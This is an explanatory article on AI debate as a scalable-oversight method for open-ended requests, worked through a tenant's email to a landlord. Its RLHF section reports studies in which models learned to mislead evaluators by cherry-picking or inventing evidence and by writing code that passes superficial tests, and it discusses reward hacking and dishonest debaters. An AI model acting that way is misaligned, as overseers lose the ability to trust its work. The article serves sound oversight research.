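# AI debate for open-ended and value-laden requests

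## How AI debate works and what it assumes about answers

AI debate is a method for training AI models on tasks whose results people struggle to check. Two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge decides who won, and the debaters are trained using that verdict as the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, which has become one of the main candidates for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people who know less than the systems do. Most experiments have used questions with a known correct answer, such as maths problems and reading tests. But people also ask AI assistants for drafts and advice, and it is less clear what winning a debate proves in these cases, because different good answers may suit different people.

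### Training from human comparisons

Debate responds to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of teaching a model what people want. In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model on responses that people wrote. They then pay raters to compare two outputs for another person's request and choose the better one. They use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

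Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the outputs, and $r$ is the score. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time, and an output that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of comparisons. The formula does not require a correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a reason for using comparisons, because nobody can write down the one right response where tone or creativity matters, and people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to compose an ideal one.

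The method does need raters who can tell which output is better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training will teach models merely to sound truthful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge each answer within 3 minutes and each program within 10. Training raised the evaluators' approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 points on the reading task and 18.3 on programming. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence,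 and the programming model had learned to write code that passed the simple tests people tend to run. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words, so the time limit may explain part of the effect, though Wen and colleagues note that people who rate outputs in practice usually work under time limits too.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, explains why a reward model cannot detect the problem from the votes alone. Raters may split evenly over two outputs because the outputs are about equally good. They may also split evenly because one is much better and the difference is hard to see, since people attend first to what is cheap to check, such as fluency, length and confidence. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

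$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after full deliberation, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ collects habits and first impressions. Suppose that $\eta$ is zero and $\Delta$ is 2. A rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the better output 88% of the time, and a rater with $\beta = 0.1$ only 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula reads the second result as near-equality. On this account an oversight method is worth having if it raises $\beta$ on the comparisons that matter, and debate tries to do so by rewarding a second model for pointing at what the rater would have missed.

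### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

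The judge also needs a rule for choosing the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debater "who said the most useful true thing" should win. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, with copies of one model on both sides, a method already used for Go. After training, the user can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2, on the theory that a model which expects opposition has learned to give answers it can defend.

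Debate depends on the central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will settle into telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because any falsehood gives the opponent an easy win. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that came with the paper, illustrates the claim with a game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see, and each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. The liar says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep the lie consistent with the surrounding details, and the dispute narrows until a single pixel can settle it. OpenAI staff found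 that the honest player tended to win when they played informally, but this evidence is anecdotal. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter and expect that it may hold only in some settings. They worry, among other things, that judges will believe whatever they want to hear.

The claim also concerns only lies, and a debater can influence a judge without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when a debate reaches the correct verdict through accurate statements, what the debaters mention and how they frame it may still steer how the judge interprets the evidence.

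### What the theory proves, and about what kind of question

Irving and colleagues support the method with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that returns 1 for true and 0 for false. In a debate of two statements, one debater, Alice, chooses $x$ to try to get a 1, and then her opponent Bob chooses $y$ to try to get a 0. Alice can win exactly when
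$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$
that is, when she can make a statement that leads the judge to answer "true" to the question $q$ whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters and a suitable fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks a single model's answer reaches only the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be far smaller. In principle, then, a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", and they do not expect real models to achieve all of PSPACE.

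Later theory has changed much of the game but kept this picture of the judge. Real debaters are imperfect, which creates a problem researchers call obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater makes a long argument whose flaw the opponent has no efficient way to find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose the latest remedy in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob must either show that small errors in them would overturn her conclusion or pick one to contest further. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the published papers support a modelling assumption, when no more than half do. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she listed, there is at least a one in four chance that it does not support the assumption. The judge then rules on that paper alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, and their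 motivating case is a social science project full of defensible choices. But their mathematics still models human judgment as an oracle that returns 0 or 1, and every problem has "yes" or "no" as its correct answer.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of debate, defines correctness more broadly. It says people often answer questions about what is better or worse poorly, because of bias or a lack of knowledge or time, but argues that the right answer still "exists as a meaningful concept". The right answer is the one a person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Under this definition, two people may have different right answers to the same question, and the essay predicts that some disagreements will survive reflection. It also says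 the concept may not be well defined for real people. The theory of debate therefore strictly needs only an answer that is right for whoever the judge represents, rather than for everyone, and a judge who can recognise that answer once the argument has become simple enough.

### Consultancy and proposer-critic debate

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, Michael and colleagues compared debate with a format they named consultancy, now the usual baseline. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues back. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst that training from human feedback might produce. The judges answered questions about a story they had not read, while the debaters and consultants, many of them from New York University's debate team, could quote from it. Judges were right in 84% of debates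 and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the difference disappeared.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and human judges who chose between two statements about little-known technologies. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above chance, whereas consultancy left it unchanged at about 50%. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no consistent benefit from debate.

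Consultancy also happens in everyday life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

Proposer-critic debate suits a task such as writing better than a debate between two rival answers. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) define it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model produces a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on the solution. In their version, both sides win or lose together. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead train the two against each other. Their judge, a weaker model, votes eight times on whether the solution is right. The solution's writer receives a reward equal to the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic receives $1-r$, so six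 votes out of eight give the writer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They tested this on maths problems, where it reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward by exploiting flaws in how that reward is measured.

Kenton and colleagues chose maths so that they could check the judge's answers, but they name "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need a method like debate. Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic puzzles, and they treat the extension to fuzzier tasks as a hypothesis. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments on such tasks, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which used debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They could measure who persuaded the judge but not how often the judge was right, because no answer key existed.

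### The landlord email

A tenant asks an assistant to write an email to the landlord about broken heating. Draft A is firm, cites the law on repairs and sets a deadline. Draft B is friendly, explains the problem and asks when someone can come. Debate is well suited to part of the choice between them. If Draft A misstates the law, an opponent can say so and the judge can look it up. Other parts of the choice, such as how firm the email should be, fit the theory less well.

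First, the request omits how long the heating has been off and whether the tenant has already written twice without a reply. The formula requires $q$ to be a complete question, and this one is not. A debater for Draft A can suppose that the landlord has been ignoring messages, while a debater for Draft B can suppose that the landlord has not yet heard about the problem. Neither is lying, but they cannot refute each other. A pixel settled the argument in the photograph game, but here the deciding fact is in the tenant's inbox. Irving and colleagues noted the general difficulty that people cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

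More information would not remove the conflict between the tenant's goals. The tenant presumably wants the heating repaired soon and also wants to stay on decent terms with the landlord. "Draft A may sour the relationship" and "Draft B is easier to put off" can both be true, so the judge may believe both debaters and still have no winner. Irving and colleagues say that debate can handle several considerations at once when they combine by some simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about the general case. Adding these two would require knowing how much each one counts, which the judge can't learn from facts about heating or tenancy law. The instruction to reward the most useful true thing has the same problem, since both statements can be true and how useful each one is depends on what the tenant cares about.

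A tenant who moves out next month has little to lose from a stern letter, while one who hopes to renew the lease for years may prefer to wait a few days and be polite. Both could send the assistant the same words, yet even after full reflection, Draft A could be better for the first tenant and Draft B for the second. Irving and colleagues used a similar example, a debate about where to go on vacation, but they imagined a judge who could rank the destinations. If raters split evenly over the two drafts, the Bradley-Terry formula gives them equal scores, even though half the raters may have pictured one tenant and half the other. In the notation of the complexity result, the function would have to return 1 for one tenant and 0 for the other given the same $q$, $x$ and $y$, which no function can do.

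Adding a variable $u$ for the tenant's circumstances and priorities fixes the formula, which becomes $H(q,u,x,y)$, and the mathematics still works. But a judge must know $u$ to apply this $H$, and the judge in training is usually a rater or a model that can learn about $u$ only from the request.

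## Turning a choice between drafts into a debate

Even when the judge knows the tenant's circumstances and priorities, an email to a landlord is neither true nor false, so the debaters have to argue about which draft is better. Each names a draft, and the judge chooses between them. In the formula $\exists x\,\forall y.\;H(q,x,y)=1$, $x$ becomes Alice's draft, $y$ becomes Bob's, and $H$ returns 1 when the judge finds Alice's draft at least as good as Bob's. The judge only has to compare the two drafts, without rating either one on its own. Irving and colleagues explain this kind of debate through their vacation example.

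### The vacation debate

A user asks where to go on vacation, and also acts as the judge.

1. Alice answers "Alaska".
2. Bob answers "Bali". It sounds warmer, so the judge now favours Bob.
3. Alice says Bali is out because the user's passport won't arrive in time. The judge now favours Alice.
4. Bob says the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Alice has no reply, and Bob wins.

The debate ends when one debater resigns because they have nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence would be a poor reason to stop. The judge may feel sure of Bali after move 2 only because they forgot about the passport, and sure of Alaska after move 3 only because they don't know about the expedited service. Alice can't switch answers. If she says "Hawaii" at move 3, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Irving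 and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. But they are interested in what debaters do at the end of training, when both should already be using their best arguments.

If the judge could rank every pair of destinations correctly, the debate could stop after move 2. Bob will name a better destination whenever one exists, so Alice must open with the best one to avoid losing. A list of 100 destinations contains 4,950 pairs, and the judge compares only one of them. The debate includes later moves because real judges often rank a pair wrongly at first, as this judge did when they overlooked the passport.

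### Why one line of argument might be enough

The debate about Bali covered only passports, not the beaches, the cost or the jet lag. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* draws a larger tree of the same debate, in which Alice could have objected that Bali is too hot. Bob would have replied that the user prefers too hot to too cold. Alice would then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and she would have lost when Bob pointed out that it is January. If Alice is good at predicting which arguments will win, choosing the passport argument suggests she expected to do no better with the heat or the cost. The judge can therefore treat her defeat as evidence about the arguments she didn't make. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between strong players is still evidence about which moves are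 good.

This inference fails if the debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win, or if the judge never settles on an answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe a question whose answer depends on whether the number of relevant facts is odd or even. Each new fact reverses the answer, so a judge who always expects no more facts confidently changes sides after every statement. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion throughout the debate to check for this. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order. If that changes the debaters' rewards by much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

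Choices between drafts have a more ordinary problem, which is that the reasons for preferring one usually add up. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. That makes sense for a chain of reasoning, which fails if one link fails, but an email may be better for five small reasons and survive the loss of one. Kovařík and Carey model this kind of choice, such as deciding which car to buy, by treating the pros and cons as independent pieces of evidence:

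$$\beta = p_0 + \text{ev}_1 + \text{ev}_2 + \dots + \text{ev}_n$$

For a choice between two emails, $\beta$ is the judge's log-odds that the firm one is better, $p_0$ is where the judge starts, and each $\text{ev}_i$ is the strength of one point, positive if it favours the firm email and negative if it favours the friendly one. Both debaters should use their strongest points. The speaking order then doesn't matter, but the length of the debate does. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the firm email has one advantage worth 3, and the friendly email has five advantages worth 1 each. If each debater can make one point, the total is $3-1=2$, and the judge gives the firm email an 88% chance of being better. If the judge hears all six points, the total is $3-5=-2$, and the chance falls to 12%. A short debate therefore favours a draft with one large advantage over a draft with many small ones.

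Irving and colleagues' remedy is for one debater to summarise all the evidence and for the other to challenge any part of the summary. Bob could claim that the friendly email's five advantages together outweigh the firm email's one, and Alice would have to dispute one of the five advantages or how large it is. This lets a short debate cover many points, provided the judge can tell how large each advantage is for this tenant.

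### When the judge's preferences go in a circle

The argument for two-move debates assumes that at least one option is as good as every other or better. Take three new drafts of the email, A, B and C, which the judge ranks on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Warmth | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

The judge compares drafts on clarity, brevity and warmth, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. A beats B on clarity and brevity, B beats C on clarity and warmth, and C beats A on warmth and brevity. Whichever draft Alice names, Bob can name one that beats it, so the second speaker always wins, and Alice's opening answer doesn't help the user decide which draft to send. Extra rounds don't help, because the judge has overlooked nothing and each verdict is correct by the judge's own rule.

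This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found it in language models' results on a large set of exam questions by treating each metric, such as accuracy, running time or output length, as a voter on which model was better. Some sets of three metrics produced a cycle, including one among versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. The search was designed to find cycles, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

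Bob loses his advantage if both debaters have to name their drafts at the same time. The game is then rock-paper-scissors. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a matching choice as 0, and let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities with which Alice names each draft. Against an opponent who always names A, she wins with C and loses with B, so her average score is $p_C - p_B$. To avoid losing on average against any of the three drafts, she needs

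$$p_C - p_B \ge 0, \qquad p_A - p_C \ge 0, \qquad p_B - p_A \ge 0$$

which is possible only if all three probabilities are equal. Each draft therefore gets one third. Irving and colleagues suggest other ways to make the speaking order fair, such as holding two debates with the roles swapped, or giving one side bonus points as in Go. These make the game fair to the debaters, but none of them gives the user a best draft.

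Choosing at random is reasonable if the user would be equally happy with any of the three. But the cycle arose because the judge counted all criteria equally and ignored how large the differences were. A tenant who cares mainly about brevity has a clear favourite, C. A judge who weighted each criterion by its priority and gave each draft a total score could not produce a cycle, because total scores can always be ranked. So a cycle may mean that the judge's rule has left out something the user cares about.

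### The von Neumann winner

Kovařík and Carey's analysis also applies to more than three drafts. Once both debaters have named their answers, perfect play in the argument that follows gives each pair of answers a fixed expected result. One debater's choice of answer is therefore a choice of row in a table of these results, and the opponent's is a choice of column. Because the game is symmetric and zero-sum, a debater always has some way of choosing, possibly at random, that at least breaks even on average against every opponent.

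When the table records which option the judge or a population prefers, researchers call this solution the von Neumann winner. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that social choice theorists had already studied it as "maximal lotteries", and that it generalises the idea of a best option. If preferences follow a single utility score and actions have predictable results, the von Neumann winner is the option with the highest score. For the three drafts, it is the equal mixture. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) makes the von Neumann winner the goal of training a language model, with the model's responses as the options.

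Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, also train a model this way. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the probability $\mathcal{P}$ that a randomly chosen person would prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy $\pi$, meaning a way of choosing responses, that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

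$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

A reward model can't represent the cyclic preferences among the three drafts, because it would need scores with $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. A preference model can, because it makes a separate prediction for each pair.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three groups of people, where each group has a firm preference about one pair and none about the others. The population's preferences form a cycle even though no individual's do. If one group makes up 30.3% of people and the other two 34.8% each, ordinary RLHF gives one response a slightly higher score than the rest and trains the model to produce it every time. If the first group became slightly larger than the others, RLHF would switch entirely to a different response. The Nash solution gives two of the responses a probability of 34.8% each and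 the third 30.3%, and it changes only gradually as the groups change size. Munos and colleagues argue that this better reflects the diversity of human preferences. That is a good argument about a population, but a tenant receives only one email, and a random draw from what everyone likes is not aimed at this tenant's preferences.

In Nash learning, the preference model compares the responses without hearing arguments about them. In a debate, the judge hears arguments first, and the table records the results. Debate could therefore remove a cycle that arises because the judge missed a flaw in one draft, but it can't remove one that follows from the judge's considered rule, as in the example of clarity, warmth and brevity.

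Cycles can also disrupt training. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes a model that beats its latest version will also beat the earlier ones. A model that has learned to answer A could next learn C, then B, then A again, beating its previous version each time but ending where it started. Munos and colleagues instead train the model against a blend of its current and original versions. They prove that in a simplified setting the model settles at an equilibrium of a game modified slightly to discourage it from straying far from its original behavior.

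### How often model judges give cyclic verdicts

Several experiments have measured cycles in language models' judgments, all with judges that compared the options directly, without hearing a debate. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two models judge three others' responses to open-ended instructions of the kind people give an assistant. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% in both cases. The figures for close competitors are probably more relevant to choosing between drafts, since drafts from one assistant are likely to be similar in quality. Part of the inconsistency came from a preference for responses in a particular position in the prompt, which is clearly an error by the judge.

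Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all sets of three summaries formed a cycle, far below the 25% that coin flips would produce. Yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, because eight summaries contain 56 sets of three. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ratings, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign that the cycles were scattered noise. The sample was small, and the judges, which included GPT-4o mini, were well behind the best models of 2026.

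Other evidence suggests that some cycles are more than noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had the larger population, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random error around a single ranking could not explain the models' inconsistencies, even when the wording and order of the options were held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, as if a model switched between sets of priorities from one occasion to the next. But for some models, predicting the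 choices took several rankings even for city populations, which have a correct order, so a mixture doesn't by itself show that values are in conflict.

Whether models' choices fit on a single scale seems to depend on the subject. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that their moral decisions often did not. By contrast, *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) found that when models compared software licences by permissiveness, only about 1% of sets of three licences formed cycles.

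A developer should handle a cycle differently depending on whether it is noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as a sign of unreliable judgments and filters those judgments out before training. It also acknowledges that responses with different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, can produce genuine cycles. Filtering out genuine cycles would discard the comparisons where the user faces a real trade-off.

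A lack of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good, either. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that a judge could invent a random ranking for each run and apply it consistently, which would produce no cycles within a run but different results between runs. They tested three models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. Neither measure can detect a perfectly consistent bias. For example, a judge that always picked the longest email would never produce a cycle, even if the tenant wanted a short one.

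### Options the judge cannot rank

A judge may also be unable to say which of two options is better. Irving and colleagues allow Alice to argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To beat her, Bob has to show an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. An advantage of Alaska counts as offsetting one of Bali's if the judge can't compare the two advantages. The judge should reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise a debater could win any debate by claiming that nobody can know.

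This standard is hard to set at the right level. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a debater's overconfidence if the opponent could not win by pointing it out.

When a question depends on a disagreement between people, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests either taking an action that is reasonable whoever is right or returning the question to human deliberation. It suggests inaction as a fallback, since that is usually safe. A polite email that names a date for the repair might suit both the tenant who is leaving and the one who hopes to stay. Inaction is less attractive here because the heating would stay off.

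A small improvement can show whether two drafts are equally good or the judge can't compare them. If two emails are exactly equally good, correcting a typo in one makes it the better email. But if one is firmer and the other warmer, and the judge can't weigh firmness against warmth at all, the correction leaves them as unsure as before. Debate can still rule out any draft that is worse than another in some way and better in none, such as the email with the typo once there is a corrected version. There may be several drafts left that no other draft beats, and Alice is safe with any of them.

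When two drafts are equally good, it matters whether the judge has to name a winner. If the judge has to choose between two equally good emails, the reward will go to whoever argued more persuasively, and training will treat the winner's email as better. The rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to defend a draft they think is worse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also allows ties and says they should be common between strong debaters, since anyone who disagrees with a true statement should lose.

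### Long documents and plans

Some answers are too long for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Each debater commits to a complete document at the start and then reveals short extracts from either document. If page 60 of Bob's document contains a serious error, Alice can show the judge that page, and Bob can't rewrite it.

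Claims about the whole document take longer to check. Suppose Alice says that 70 of Bob's 100 pages are too technical for the user, and Bob says she is exaggerating. Alice states how many of the 70 fall in each half of the document, and Bob picks the half where he thinks she has overcounted. They repeat this with the chosen half, up to seven halvings in all, until one page is left for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues note that even for a simple average, the length of the debate must grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The method works because technical pages can be counted one at a time. It is less suited to deciding whether the document reads well from beginning to end, because the judge can't tell that from a single page.

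Plans are harder to debate because each step may depend on what happened after the last one. The tenant sends an email, waits for a reply, and then decides what to do next. Irving and colleagues propose holding one debate for each action during training. This multiplies the work for human judges, so the researchers also suggest training a model to predict the verdicts and having people judge only some of the debates.

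Judging one action at a time can also produce a plan nobody would have chosen. Suppose every Monday the debaters compare another friendly reminder with a formal notice. One more week of waiting does little harm, so the judge may prefer the reminder every time, and the tenant may spend the whole winter without heating. A debater can prevent this by arguing about the whole sequence in the first week, but then must predict how the landlord will behave.

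Irving and colleagues have no good solution for debates about uncertain predictions. A misleading debater can describe a series of events that are each plausible but very unlikely to all happen. Alice might say that a formal notice will offend the landlord, who will then consult a lawyer, refuse to renew the lease, demand payment for old damage and write the tenant a bad reference. If each event has an even chance of following the one before, the whole series has about a 3% chance of happening. Bob can answer with an equally plausible story in which the landlord reads the notice and sends a plumber. But a dishonest debater can use the same reply against a fair prediction, and Irving and colleagues leave open how to distinguish the two cases.

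## Separating facts from the user's priorities

A debate may help predict whether a formal notice would make the landlord refuse to renew the lease, but the tenant decides how much the renewal matters. This suggests a division of labour in which the debaters argue about the consequences of each draft, the judge rules on those consequences, and the user decides how important each one is. The judge would still need to know the tenant's circumstances, such as whether the landlord has answered earlier emails, but would no longer have to guess the tenant's priorities.

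### The break-even weight

Suppose the tenant has two goals, a quick repair and good relations with the landlord. After hearing a debate, the judge scores each draft from 0 to 1 on both. These scores are invented:

| | Speed of repair | Good relations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft A (firm) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Draft B (friendly) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Let $w$ be the tenant's priority weight on speed, a number between 0 and 1 for how much speed counts against good relations. Good relations then get a weight of $1-w$, and the total scores are

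$$A = 0.8w + 0.4(1-w), \qquad B = 0.6w + 0.9(1-w)$$

The totals are equal at the break-even weight, $w = 0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71. The 0.5 is Draft B's lead on good relations, and the 0.7 is that lead plus Draft A's lead of 0.2 on speed. A tenant who gives speed more than the break-even weight should send Draft A, and one who gives it less should send Draft B.

Now a debater shows that the landlord ignored two friendly emails last week. The judge lowers Draft B's speed score from 0.6 to 0.2, so Draft A's lead on speed grows to 0.6. The break-even weight falls to $0.5/1.1$, or about 0.45. A tenant with a weight of 0.6 used to prefer Draft B by 0.72 to 0.64, and now prefers Draft A by 0.64 to 0.48. A tenant with a weight of 0.3 can accept the same fact and still prefer Draft B, by 0.69 to 0.52.

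Sometimes the facts settle the choice whatever the user's priorities. If a debater had instead shown that Draft A cites the wrong law, and the judge had cut its speed score from 0.8 to 0.5, Draft B would have scored higher on both goals and no weight would have favoured Draft A. Otherwise, the assistant only needs to find out whether the user's weight is above or below the break-even point. It may be able to ask the user or infer this from the request.

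### Goals that do not add up

The calculation assumes that enough goodwill can make up for any delay. A tenant with a newborn may reject that assumption and require a speed score of at least 0.5. The news about the emails then rules out Draft B, even if the tenant otherwise gives speed a weight of only 0.3. The value of one goal may also depend on how well the email achieves the other. For example, a tenant who will move out if the heating stays off has little use for good relations with the landlord in that case.

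Irving and colleagues were unsure whether debate could handle cases like these. The remedy is fairly simple for the tenant with the baby, who states the requirement so that the debaters can argue about whether each draft meets it. Interactions between goals are harder, because the user would have to say how much they value each combination of outcomes, and the number of combinations grows quickly as goals are added.

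Even when scores on the goals can be added together, a weight means little unless the user knows what the scores stand for. Suppose a speed score of 1 means a repair tomorrow and 0 means no repair all winter. A weight of 0.6 means that going from no repair to a repair tomorrow is worth one and a half times as much as going from the worst possible relations to the best. If the judge redefines 0 as a repair in two weeks, the speed scale covers a much less important difference, so the tenant should give it less weight. If the judge chooses the scales without telling the user, that choice can change the result even when the judge gets every fact right.

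### Facts in loaded terms

Debaters may also find it hard to describe consequences without judging them. In the example, a debater said that the landlord ignored two emails, but the inbox shows only that nobody replied. "Ignored" implies that the landlord read the emails and chose not to answer. A judge who accepts the word may give Draft B a lower speed score than one who considers that the landlord might be abroad. The word also makes the landlord sound unreasonable, which may lead the judge to think good relations are not worth having. That is a judgment about priorities, which the tenant was supposed to make.

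*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that values depend on so many facts that machine learning models cannot cleanly separate the two. Applying a rule that mentions gender, for example, requires a model that can recognise gender, and some commercial classifiers that misclassified 1% of white men misclassified up to 34% of black women. Asking people which of two statements is better also mixes facts with values, since they may prefer one statement because it is true and another because it is kind. The essay warns that a system could learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because such language makes them more convincing.

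*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* makes a more radical objection. It rejects the usual assumption that reasonable people will come to agree on facts and differ only in their opinions, because communities also have norms about what counts as a fact. This objection seems stronger for some of the judge's scores than for others. A tenant and a judge from different backgrounds will probably agree on whether the landlord replied, but may disagree about whether a blunt email damages a relationship.

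An opponent can challenge a loaded word and offer plainer wording, such as "has not replied in nine days". But this works only if the judge will rule against a debater for misleading wording. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose using debates to check papers written by an AI research agent, for example by asking whether a paper contains untrue claims. They note that these debates might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but say it may be even harder to judge than the first.

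Words can also change meaning during a debate. In one part of an argument, "good relations" might mean that the landlord doesn't send an angry reply, and in another that the landlord renews the lease. Buhl and colleagues worry that a judge who sees only the last step of a long argument would not notice such a switch. Some forms of debate include cross-examination, which punishes a debater for inconsistent claims, but the form in their proposal does not.

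### What a short debate can leave out

Even with neutral wording, a debate may end before anyone has mentioned a fact that matters. Kovařík and Carey study this problem with a simplified model called feature debate. In the model, a complete description of the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1:

$$w = (w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots)$$

Here $w$ is the world, described as a list of features, not a priority weight. One feature might be whether the landlord has replied, and another how cold the flat is. A question is a function $f$ that turns the list into a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is $f(w)$. Draft B's speed score could be such a number. Kovařík and Carey note that a question with several dimensions can become several debates with one dimension each, which suits scoring each goal separately.

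The game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge knows only how likely each possible world was beforehand.
2. The debaters give their answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, at the same time.
3. They take turns revealing one feature each, in random speaking order, until each has revealed $N$ features. The model leaves out lies, because the judge could check a feature and punish a false claim.
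4. The judge updates on the revealed features and forms an estimate $\hat f$, which is the average of $f$ over the worlds that are still possible. The judge does not consider why the debaters chose those features.
5. The first debater receives $u_1$, and the second receives $-u_1$, where

$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

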